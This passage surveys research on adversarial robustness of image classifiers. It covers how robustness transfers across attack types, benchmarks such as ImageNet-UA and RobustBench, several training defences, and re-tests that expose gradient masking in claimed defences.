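Training on l2 attacks gave slightly lower accuracy against l-infinity attacks than l-infinity training did, but higher accuracy against all four other types. This is partly because the largest l2 limit in the experiment, 4,800, allows every l-infinity change of up to 12 brightness steps. Changing all 150,528 pixel values in a picture by 12 steps gives an l2 size of about 4,660. The same l2 limit also allows a few values to change by far more than 32 steps, the largest l-infinity limit in the experiment.

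By contrast, elastic training at strengths of 4 or more generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against every other type.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, built a similar grid with the same type of network on 100 ImageNet classes. They limited the strength of each attack so that people noticed the changes about equally often. To set these limits, they showed people an original and an altered picture for one second each, with a short blank in between, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 1,000 answers for each attack and strength. The recolouring attack shifts similar colours in similar ways across the picture.

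| Training attack | Unaltered | l-infinity | l2 | JPEG | StAdv | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| l-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% |
| l2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| JPEG | 84.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 74.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| StAdv | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% |
| Recolouring | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 69.3% |

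Robustness carries over partly between related norms, and it can carry over more in one direction than the other. The network trained against l2 attacks kept 46.1% accuracy under l-infinity attack, while the one trained against l-infinity attacks kept only 3.7% under l2 attack. Robustness carries over weakly to very different kinds of change. Training on StAdv or recolouring attacks protected the network against almost nothing else, and l-infinity training barely helped against StAdv.

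This grid could not have shown negative transfer, because the ordinary network's accuracy is already about zero in nearly every column. Kang and colleagues could detect the harm from elastic training because they used weaker attacks, under which the other networks still classified some images correctly.

### The unforeseen-adversaries benchmark

Five or six attacks are a small sample of what an attacker might do. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a larger test, ImageNet-UA. The paper's latest version has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, and none directly limits a norm of the pixel change. Eight core attacks determine the score, and designers may tune their defences on the other eleven. The core set includes JPEG and elastic attacks, as well as Snow, which draws snowflakes over the picture; Wood, which overlays wavy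 rings like wood grain; and Glitch, which shifts the colour channels within horizontal bars.

All of them have the same form,

x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where A draws the distortion and δ holds its adjustable settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake. PGD searches over δ instead of over pixels. The main score, UA2, is the average accuracy under the eight core attacks at medium strength.

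The paper's approach to calibration has changed. In the first version, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) compared each defence with networks trained on the test attack itself:

score = 100 × (sum of the defence's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

The score is the defence's total accuracy over six strengths of an attack, as a percentage of the total reached by training directly against that attack. A defence whose accuracies add up to 150 points, where direct training reaches 300, scores 50. Defences are therefore not marked down because an attack is hard, but the method requires dozens of trained networks. The latest version uses plain accuracy at fixed strengths. To check that pictures remain recognisable at medium strength, it had people classify them, and they chose the right class for 95.4% of unaltered pictures and 91.2% of altered ones. The exception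 was the Glitch attack, where they were right for only 80.2%.

For ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet data set, Kaufmann and colleagues report:

| Training attack | Unaltered | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| l-infinity, 2/255 | 69.1% | 6.4% |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 63.9% | 7.9% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% |
| l2, 1 | 69.1% | 6.4% |
| l2, 3 | 62.8% | 12.2% |
| l2, 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% |

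The network trained at 8/255 kept 38.9% accuracy under an l-infinity attack of 4/255, so about a quarter of that robustness carried over to the average core attack. Accuracy varied widely across the core attacks, from 23.9% under Wood to 0.7% under Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend l2 training as the stronger baseline, but its advantage here comes entirely from the JPEG attack, where the l2-trained network scored 39.7% and the l-infinity-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, l2 training had no overall advantage, with an average of 10.2% against 10.4% for l-infinity training. The transform behind JPEG roughly preserves l2 size, so a network that resists l2 changes to pixels should also resist l2 changes to frequency coefficients. The JPEG attack is therefore closer to a new norm than to a new kind of change.

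Adversarial training also helped only when the distortions were optimised to fool the network. When Kaufmann and colleagues applied the same distortions with random settings, the ordinary network scored 55.2% and the l-infinity-trained one 40.6%. Each score was roughly three quarters of that network's accuracy on unaltered images.

The first version contains an especially clear case of Goodhart's law. It scored networks trained with increasing l-infinity limits on 100 classes, both on l-infinity attacks and on six others (l1, elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor noise):

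| l-infinity training limit | Unaltered | Score on l-infinity attacks | Mean score on the six others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

When the training limit rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the score on the attack used in training rose by 17 points, while the score on the other attacks fell by almost five. Lower accuracy on unaltered images cannot fully explain the fall, because the network trained on l2 attacks with a limit of 4,800 was only 68.3% accurate on unaltered images and still scored 50.5 on the six other attacks. The latest version shows no such fall, but its training limits stop at 8/255, and the earlier decline began only above that limit.

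The benchmark's own attacks rely on plain PGD, which can miss adversarial examples that stronger attacks find. DINOv2, a large network trained without adversarial examples, has the highest UA2 score among the models that Kaufmann and colleagues highlight, 27.7%. Under an l-infinity attack of 4/255, it kept 15.3% accuracy against PGD but none against the first two attacks in AutoAttack. The accuracy of the l-infinity-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Stronger versions of the benchmark's attacks, such as those using snowflakes or polygons, might likewise lower some UA2 scores much more than others.

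### Why robustness to different attacks can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that for some data no classifier can resist two types of attack at once, so poor transfer may not always mean that a network has failed to learn something it could have.

Their example has two classes, +1 and −1, with one strong feature, x₀, and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with a fixed probability, say 95%, and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each weak feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean η times the label. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a single weak feature is nearly useless, but the sign of the weak features' sum matches the label 97.7% of the time.

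An l-infinity attacker who may change every feature by 0.04 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02. The sum of the weak features then gives the right answer only 2.3% of the time, but the strong feature x₀, which is 1 or −1, keeps its sign. An l1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip x₀ from 1 to −1, but can move the sum of the weak features, which is about 200, by at most 2.

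A classifier can rely on x₀ to resist the l-infinity attack or on the sum to resist the l1 attack, but it can't resist both. An input whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features indicate −1 could be a +1 example after the l-infinity attack or a −1 example after the l1 attack, and the two cases have the same distribution. Either label is right in one case and wrong in the other. The classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and their average is 50%, no better than guessing.

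Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for l-infinity changes combined with small rotations and shifts. They arrange the features in a grid, so a shift moves x₀ to one of N positions. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 49. A classifier that resists shifts has to ignore every position where x₀ might be, which leaves it only the weak features, and the l-infinity attack can override those. The average error is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

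These distributions are artificial, and Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that photographs have the same structure. But they prove that a trade-off can come from the data, in which case a larger network or longer training would not remove it.

### Training on several attacks at once

The obvious remedy is to train on every attack that matters. Tramèr and Boneh tried two strategies. One trains on the adversarial examples from all the attacks, and the other uses only the most damaging example for each picture. On CIFAR-10 they combined an l-infinity limit of 4/255 with an l1 limit of 2000/255, and counted a picture under "either attack" only if the network withstood both:

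| Training | l-infinity | l1 | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| l1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| All examples | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Most damaging example | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

One network could reach 66.2% in the last column if the two kinds of robustness did not conflict. The best network fell about five points short, a modest gap compared with the theoretical example. The l1-trained network also did surprisingly well under l-infinity attack, even though changing every value by 4/255 produces a change about six times the l1 size it was trained to resist. Overlap between the sets of allowed changes therefore cannot explain all of the transfer between norms.

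Rotations and shifts gave a similar result. A network trained only on l-infinity attacks had 8.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose either an l-infinity change or a rotation and shift. Training on the more damaging of the two raised accuracy to 65.7%, compared with a possible 71.0%.

On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained at an l-infinity limit of 0.3 had learned first-layer filters that respond only when a pixel value exceeds 0.3. Black pixels therefore stay below the threshold under an l-infinity attack. An l2 attack can push them over it, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD can't use it to choose which pixels to brighten. Under l2 PGD, this network's accuracy was 78.1%, higher than the 74.7% of a network trained on l2 attacks. When gradient-free attacks were included, the l-infinity-trained network's accuracy fell to 11.3%, while the l2-trained network's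 was still 71.8%.

Networks trained on l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks together learned the same thresholds. This training produced gradient masking, and the training loss fell partly because PGD had stopped finding l1 and l2 adversarial examples. The better of the two training strategies reached only 52.4% accuracy against all three types of attack.

An attacker can also mix types of change. Tramèr and Boneh combined a partial rotation and shift with a partial l-infinity change, which together used one full budget. This lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained on both types from 65.7% to 56.0%, and that of a comparable MNIST network from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing l-infinity and l1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%, which agrees with their proof that such mixtures give the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier.

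Training on more varied perturbations or images seems to improve robustness to attacks not used in training, at least for small images. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a method that trains on several norms, using a second network to generate the noise. It scored 51.1% on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark, compared with 39.8% for l-infinity training, even though the benchmark's eight attacks are not norm-bounded. Combining l-infinity training at 8/255 with PixMix, which augments the training images, raised the score from 41.4% to 47.4%.

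### Training against a learned distance

Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a single training attack broad enough to cover most subtle changes. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), limits the change by LPIPS, the learned measure of visible difference that also bounded the low-frequency attack on DiffPure. LPIPS passes two pictures through a neural network, rescales the activations in each layer and compares the resulting lists of numbers:

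d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

where φ(x) is the full list for picture x. Averaged over pictures, LPIPS distances from AlexNet, an older image network, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed an attack.

PAT uses the usual min-max formula, with the inner maximum taken over all pictures whose LPIPS distance from the original is at most ε. Because this set has an awkward shape, the attack doesn't project back onto it at every step. It maximises

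loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

so that exceeding the limit costs more the further the picture strays. The network that measures the distance can be AlexNet or the classifier itself.

On the 100 ImageNet classes, the version that uses the classifier itself compares with l2 training as follows:

| Test attack | l2 training | PAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| l-infinity | 46.1% | 45.0% |
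| l2 | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| StAdv | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| Any of the five | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| Strongest LPIPS attack | 0.5% | 2.4% |

PAT did slightly worse against the two norms and JPEG. It did better against the two kinds of change furthest from l2, which is unusual among the methods here. Under StAdv attack on CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version had an accuracy of 64.5%, compared with 53.9% for a network trained on StAdv itself. When the attacker could use any of four attacks, its accuracy was 27.8%, compared with 21.4% for a network trained on the most damaging of the four, and it took a quarter of the time to train. But its accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for that network.

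It is debatable whether these five attacks were really unseen, because PAT trained on many pictures like the ones they produce, though not on the attacks themselves. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) points out that the LPIPS attack used in training already covers a large part of the changes in the tests. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same overlap, since nearly every picture vulnerable to l2 or StAdv attacks was also vulnerable to their LPIPS attack.

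PAT did not make the network robust to all small LPIPS changes either. The strongest LPIPS attack, which is more thorough than the fast version used in training, reduced accuracy to 2.4% (last row of the table).

ImageNet-UA is a better test of new kinds of change, since it includes snowflakes, polygons and wood grain. On 100 classes, Kaufmann and colleagues measured a UA2 score of 26.2% for PAT and 25.0% for the best l2-trained network. PAT's lead of about one point was much smaller than its lead in its designers' tests.

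### Penalising movement in the class scores

Dai and colleagues give "unforeseen" a strict meaning. If S is the set of changes allowed in training and T the set available to the attacker, T must contain all of S and something more. They then ask how much worse the loss can be over T than over S. Their answer depends on the variation of a network's features h:

V(h, T) = E[ max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

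where x₁ and x₂ are any two versions of a picture that T allows. In their main experiments h is simply the list of class scores, and the bound becomes

loss over T − loss over S ≤ ρ · V(h, T)

where ρ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the scores. For the usual cross-entropy loss ρ is at most √2, so if the scores move by no more than 0.5 on average, the loss can rise by at most 0.71.

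A designer who doesn't know T can't calculate V(h, T), so the method needs an increasing function s for which s(V(h, S)) is always at least V(h, T). Dai and colleagues prove that such a function exists for linear features and norm-bounded changes, under a condition that makes the features sensitive to every direction. If S contains only the unaltered picture, no such function exists in general, because a network's variation over S is zero however much it varies elsewhere. They also measured variation in real networks, using 315 saved copies for each training norm, and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope was enough to link the l-infinity and l2 sets. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose.

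Variation regularisation adds a penalty to adversarial training,

λ · max over x′, x″ ∈ S of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

which keeps the scores close together across S. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 cover all three meanings of "unseen". In the last four rows, the attacker can also use the training attack.

| Test attack | l-infinity training | With penalty | l2 training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
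| None | 82.83% | 72.91% | 88.49% | 85.21% |
| The training attack | 47.47% | 48.84% | 66.65% | 67.38% |
| l-infinity, 12/255 | 28.09% | 33.69% | 6.44% | 13.43% |
| l2, 1 | 24.94% | 24.38% | 34.72% | 40.74% |
| StAdv | 4.38% | 18.62% | 0.76% | 34.40% |
| Any attack tested | 2.48% | 12.59% | 0.33% | 11.77% |

After l-infinity training at 8/255, the penalty added 5.6 points at a new strength, nothing for a new norm, and 14.2 points against StAdv. After l2 training at 0.5, it added 6.0, 7.0 and 33.6 points respectively. The largest gains were against StAdv, a new kind of change for which Dai and colleagues had neither proved nor measured the link their theory needs. The penalty works better than the theory can currently explain, but an attacker free to choose among the attacks still fools these networks on about seven of every eight pictures.

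The bound also suggests why accuracy on unaltered pictures falls. A network that gives every picture the same scores has zero variation and identical losses over S and T, but it is useless as a classifier. The penalty moves the network slightly towards giving every picture the same scores.

Adding the penalty to PAT raised accuracy under the strongest LPIPS attack from 9.8% to 30.8% on CIFAR-10. On the 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the penalty raised PAT's score from 26.2% to 29.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 75.0% to 69.4%.

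### Adding attacks as they appear

A designer could also accept that a new attack will work at first and aim to recover quickly. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, set two limits on the loss, a looser one for a short period after a new attack appears and a stricter one for all other times. They train the network on the initially known attacks for 100 passes over the data, then fine-tune it for 10 passes whenever a new one appears.

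Fine-tuning has the same problem as elastic training. A network that adapts to StAdv loses some of its robustness to l2 attacks. The designer can include the old attacks in fine-tuning, for example by choosing them more often when the network does badly against them, but this slows the update.

Dai and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the losses under any two attacks, even if neither attack's set of changes contains the other's. The gap is at most a constant times the sum of how far each attack can move the class scores from those for the unaltered picture, plus a sampling error that shrinks as the number of pictures grows. They therefore penalise how far the current training attack can move the scores, both in initial training and during fine-tuning.

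In a sequence of l2, StAdv and recolouring attacks, the penalty raised accuracy by 5.48 points against an attacker who could choose any of the three. The experiments covered more than 100 combinations of twelve attack types, nine of which were not norm-bounded. A penalty based on random noise, which requires less computation, also helped the initial network resist new attacks, but during fine-tuning only the penalty based on adversarial examples preserved robustness to earlier attacks.

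Only the initial network's performance, before fine-tuning, is evidence of how robust the network is to unseen attacks. The gain after fine-tuning is measured once the network has already trained on those attacks.

### One network for a range of strengths

A network trained against an attack at one strength can fail against the same attack at a higher strength. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each of several l-infinity limits. The network trained at 1/255 scored 86.80% under PGD at that limit but 20.50% at 8/255, while the network trained at 8/255 scored 43.10% at 8/255. Training at 8/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.09% to 84.07%.

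Their Threat Conditional Network takes the strength of the attack as a second input. A small additional network turns the limit ε into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's features:

features = (1 + Γ(ε)) · F(x) + B(ε)

where F(x) is the original feature map and Γ and B come from the additional network. Training draws ε at random from the chosen range. This adds 4.6% more parameters, far less than keeping a separate network for every strength.

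| Test limit | Best separately trained network | Threat Conditional Network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 93.85% |
| 1/255 | 86.80% | 87.46% |
| 2/255 | 79.28% | 80.49% |
| 4/255 | 65.71% | 66.36% |
| 8/255 | 43.10% | 45.16% |

Training included all five strengths, so the table shows that one network can replace several, but it doesn't show resistance to anything unseen. According to the abstract, the method also generalises to new strengths. The result also depends on the data and network. With a larger network on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in many classes, the conditional network scored 21.82% at strength 8/255, while the separately trained network scored 39.61%.

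The method also requires the user to choose ε before classifying a picture, usually without knowing whether the picture has been attacked or how strongly. The 93.85% on unaltered pictures and the 45.16% at 8/255 come from different settings of the second input, so a user who must choose one setting cannot count on both.

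## Comparisons across many published defences

Transfer experiments compare a few networks that one team trained under matched conditions. Comparisons of dozens of published defences lack that control, because the models differ in architecture, data, size and training all at once. These comparisons can show how often claims of robustness fail and what highly ranked models have in common, but explaining why a particular model fails still requires analysing that defence individually, as Tramèr and colleagues did with Deep Bayes.

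### How RobustBench ranks models

Croce and colleagues maintain RobustBench, the main ranking for norm-bounded robustness. They run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, with the same perturbation limits for every entry. If another attack gives a lower accuracy, they list that too and use it to rank the model. Each submission must include a public paper and a copy of the trained weights. Designers can temporarily enter a score they measured themselves, but RobustBench marks it as unverified.

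The rules exclude randomised classifiers, classifiers with an optimisation loop, and models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for example because they round the pixel values first. That leaves out diffusion purifiers, the Robust Diffusion Classifier, ABS and any Bayesian network that draws new weights for each prediction, so the ranking mostly compares adversarially trained networks.

Croce and colleagues chose one fixed set of attacks because adaptive attacks take a long time and vary between evaluators, which makes their results hard to compare. AutoAttack needs no tuning, and they argue that it is accurate for nearly all models that meet the rules. Designers could adapt their defences to AutoAttack, so RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially on models that AutoAttack flags as doubtful.

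The flag appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added it because of a k-Winners-Take-All network with a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.40%. The flag only detects masking that Square Attack can get around, so finding other masking still depends on someone designing a better attack.

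The 2021 paper *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* raises a different objection, that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong because simple detectors catch nearly all of its adversarial examples. But AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection, and the Deep Bayes detectors also looked useful until someone designed an attack against them.

### The top entries

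In the tables that Croce and colleagues publish with their code, the highest CIFAR-10 entry at the l-infinity limit of 8/255 is a WideResNet-94-16, a very large adversarially trained network from 2024. It has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The highest ImageNet entry, at 4/255, is MIMIR, whose paper first appeared in December 2023. It has 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

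The ranking has changed little since then. The RobustBench code last changed in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking, none from after 2024. Stronger defences may exist that nobody has submitted.

In March 2021 the best CIFAR-10 entry scored 66.56%, so the record rose by about seven points in three years. Much of the progress came from larger networks and more training images. One 2023 method scored 67.31% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 70.69% with the larger WideResNet-70-16. It trained both on images from a diffusion model, using 50 million for the larger network. Generative models have thus helped the top-ranked entries by supplying images for adversarial training, not by acting as classifiers.

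Robust models are still less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the CIFAR-10 entries with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found that the entries were 7.59 percentage points less accurate on average. For the 41 entries whose architecture matched exactly, the average gap was 7.92 points.

### A method that gained only under AutoAttack

MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. The operation also makes gradients less useful, which an attacker can get around with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A fixed set of attacks that doesn't include BPDA can therefore overstate the network's robustness.

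| Data set and network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appears to add between one and two points to each of the three networks' scores. According to RobustBench, the 68.94% comes from combining AutoAttack's two PGD variants with BPDA, as does the 42.25% on CIFAR-100. Under the stronger attack, all three networks score slightly lower than they did without MeanSparse.

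Which model ranks first also depends on the choice of attack. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone and calls a MeanSparse network the most robust on CIFAR-10. RobustBench ranks it second because it uses the lower accuracy measured under another attack. The precaution against over-adaptation worked here, but only after someone had tested MeanSparse with an attack suited to it.

### How often claims fail under re-tests

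Three large re-tests held the networks and the allowed changes fixed and improved the attack:

| Re-test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 49 CIFAR-10 models | AutoAttack was more than 10 points below the reported score for 13 models, and more than 30 points below for 8 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 defences | Adaptive attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 |
| Yao and colleagues | 24 defences | An automated search found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 |

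The rates differ partly because the two studies sampled different kinds of defences. Croce and Hein included many ordinary adversarially trained networks, whose scores usually fall only a little. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that leading conferences had accepted and that each illustrated a distinct idea. They did not drop any defence after seeing the results, but the sample was not random. If it had been, 13 failures out of 13 would imply with 95% confidence that at least 79% of such defences fail. The rate among the defences they sampled from could be higher or lower.

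Designers had already tested nearly all 13 defences against some form of adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of papers with such tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Most of the 13 ended up no more robust than a baseline network. Several designers had also combined their defence with adversarial training, and many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

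Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the work of designing adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had concluded could not be automated. Their program first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack, by removing layers or replacing their gradients with approximations. It then searches over attack algorithms, settings and loss functions, trying many combinations on a few pictures and keeping the best quarter for testing on more. Once it has found a good attack, it searches for another that works on the pictures where the first one failed.

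This program can only combine techniques that people have put into its library, whereas an AI agent could in principle invent its own. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark in which the best agent solved 75% of simplified exercises but broke only 13% of the defences in their original code. A stronger language model solved 54% of the exercises and broke 21% of the defences. Agents have improved quickly since then, so these figures probably understate what current ones can do.

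A better attack can also change how models rank. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) replaced PGD's random starting directions with directions adapted to each model, and stopped attacking images that were unlikely to be misclassified. Accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points for three of the four defences, but the fourth, Feature Scatter, fell from 52.98% to 36.72% and moved from third place to last.

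Different attacks tend to give similar results on leading adversarially trained networks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that a differently designed attack matched AutoAttack on top RobustBench models, which makes it less likely that their scores depend on a quirk of AutoAttack. There may still be adversarial examples that both attacks miss, and Talluri notes that even TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings.

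The re-tests leave little doubt that the attack gap is common in image classification, and it is sometimes larger than the whole claimed benefit of a defence. Stronger attacks also often overturn the designers' results for language-model defences.

### The multi-resolution ensemble

One of the clearest recent failures is a defence that appeared to beat every model on RobustBench. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) started from an ordinary pretrained ResNet-152. Their classifier receives several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, stacked as one input. It makes a prediction from each of several layers and combines them.

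They expected this to work because a change that fools the classifier at one resolution may do little at another, and a change that fools the final layer often leaves predictions from earlier layers intact. An attacker would therefore have to fool many predictors at once.

Simply averaging the predictors' scores would let one very confident predictor outvote the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead used a rule called CrossMax:

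1. Subtract each predictor's highest score from all its scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining score that any predictor gives it.
3. Give each class the median of its remaining scores, or another fixed rank such as the third highest.

For example, suppose three predictors give "cat" and "dog" the scores (3, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 20), and an attack has fooled the third. With averaging, "dog" wins with a score of 7.3 to 1.7. Step 1 turns the scores into (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0). Step 2 changes nothing, because the highest score for each class is already zero. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so "cat" wins.

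Without adversarial training, the defence scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. With some adversarial training, it reached about 78% and 51%, roughly five and nine points above the best results at the time. Attacks on the classifier produced changes that looked like the target class, which suggested it had learned features similar to those people use.

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) re-tested the defence and found that its random noise and its method of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking. With standard adaptive techniques at the same limit of 8/255, they reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. Their starting figure for CIFAR-10 was ten points below the original paper's 72%, so the two tests do not match exactly, but that difference is small compared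 with the drop to 4%.

CrossMax makes gradients less useful because its median passes on only one predictor's score for each class. A small change to the image can switch which predictor that is, and the gradient carries no information about the others. The noise also changes the gradient on every run. k-Winners-Take-All has a similar problem.

RobustBench would not have accepted this defence, because its rules exclude classifiers that use random numbers. Comparing it with the ranked models was therefore misleading. AutoAttack is a reasonable test for those models, but the same percentage is much weaker evidence of robustness for a defence that the rules exclude. The same applies to the Robust Diffusion Classifier, whose 75.67% would otherwise put it above the top-ranked model.

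### Rankings with more types of attack

The re-tests described so far kept the threat model fixed. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) widened it by testing 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in total. These included attacks bounded by several different norms, spatial changes and colour changes.

Average accuracy over the attacks had improved with newer defences, but the average hid failures against individual attacks. All 16 models did worse than random guessing against their worst attack, which means less than 10% on a data set with ten classes. This result depends on the strongest attack setting in the range, since a strong enough attack defeats any model.

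Talluri concludes from this work that new attacks can reverse a ranking based on a fixed set of attacks. Talluri also reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case accuracy for leading CIFAR-10 models across several kinds of change. In a table in the same paper, Talluri appears to credit a gap of about that size to *MultiRobustBench*, so the two figures may not be independent.

An example that Croce and colleagues provide with the RobustBench code shows how ranks can change even without an attacker. They tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog:

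| Network | Under AutoAttack, 8/255 | In heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 0.00% | 74.4% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 49.25% | 38.8% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet-34-20 | 53.42% | 22.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarially trained with extra data | 59.53% | 31.1% |

The ordinary network ranks first in fog, although it ranks last under attack. But fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, the ordinary network scores 73.46%, while the best l-infinity-trained model in the corruption ranking scores 82.82%. Adversarial training therefore helps with some image changes and hurts with others, and we cannot tell which from an l-infinity score.

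These results are evidence of a threat-model gap, but they cover fewer models than the results for the attack gap. *MultiRobustBench* covers 16 models, while Bunzel counted 186 entries across four RobustBench rankings, so nobody yet knows how the whole list would reorder.

### Shared weaknesses

If highly ranked models made different mistakes, an attacker who broke one would learn little about the others. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested this in 2026 on four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench. It took 500 images that all four classified correctly, made adversarial examples on one model with ten steps of PGD at 4/255, and tried them on the other three.

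| Made on | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

Adversarial examples made against another model succeeded on an average of 5.8% of pictures, about 18% as often as a direct attack on the same target. The classifiers share some weaknesses, but most attacks that succeed on one fail on another.

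The study also mapped which pixels each model was sensitive to, and in which direction. The maps for adversarially trained models resembled each other, while those for ordinary models were almost unrelated. This supports the idea that adversarial training leads different architectures to learn similar features. The paper's warning that breaking one defence exposes a whole family of them seems too strong for these classifiers, given the low transfer rates.

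The same study generated adversarial examples through a simple diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested them on eight other purifiers based on filtering, compression or diffusion. With perturbations limited to 4/255, the examples succeeded between 58.0% and 96.2% of the time, averaging about 79%. PGD that ignored the purifiers succeeded about 16% of the time. Because the attacker had never used the target purifier, keeping its design secret would have helped little.

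All eight purifiers passed their images to the same ordinary ResNet-50, which the attacker knew. This shared classifier must account for part of the transfer, but not all of it. Adversarial examples made through a simple averaging filter in front of the same ResNet-50 succeeded against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for those made through the diffusion purifier.

Adversarially trained models can also be better sources of attacks on ordinary networks. With perturbations limited to 16/255, examples made with plain PGD on a robust Swin-B fooled four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average. Examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three others only 6.2% of the time, and the best specialised transfer attack raised this to 71.9%. A robust model responds mainly to features that matter for recognising the object, so changing those features is more likely to affect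 other networks too.

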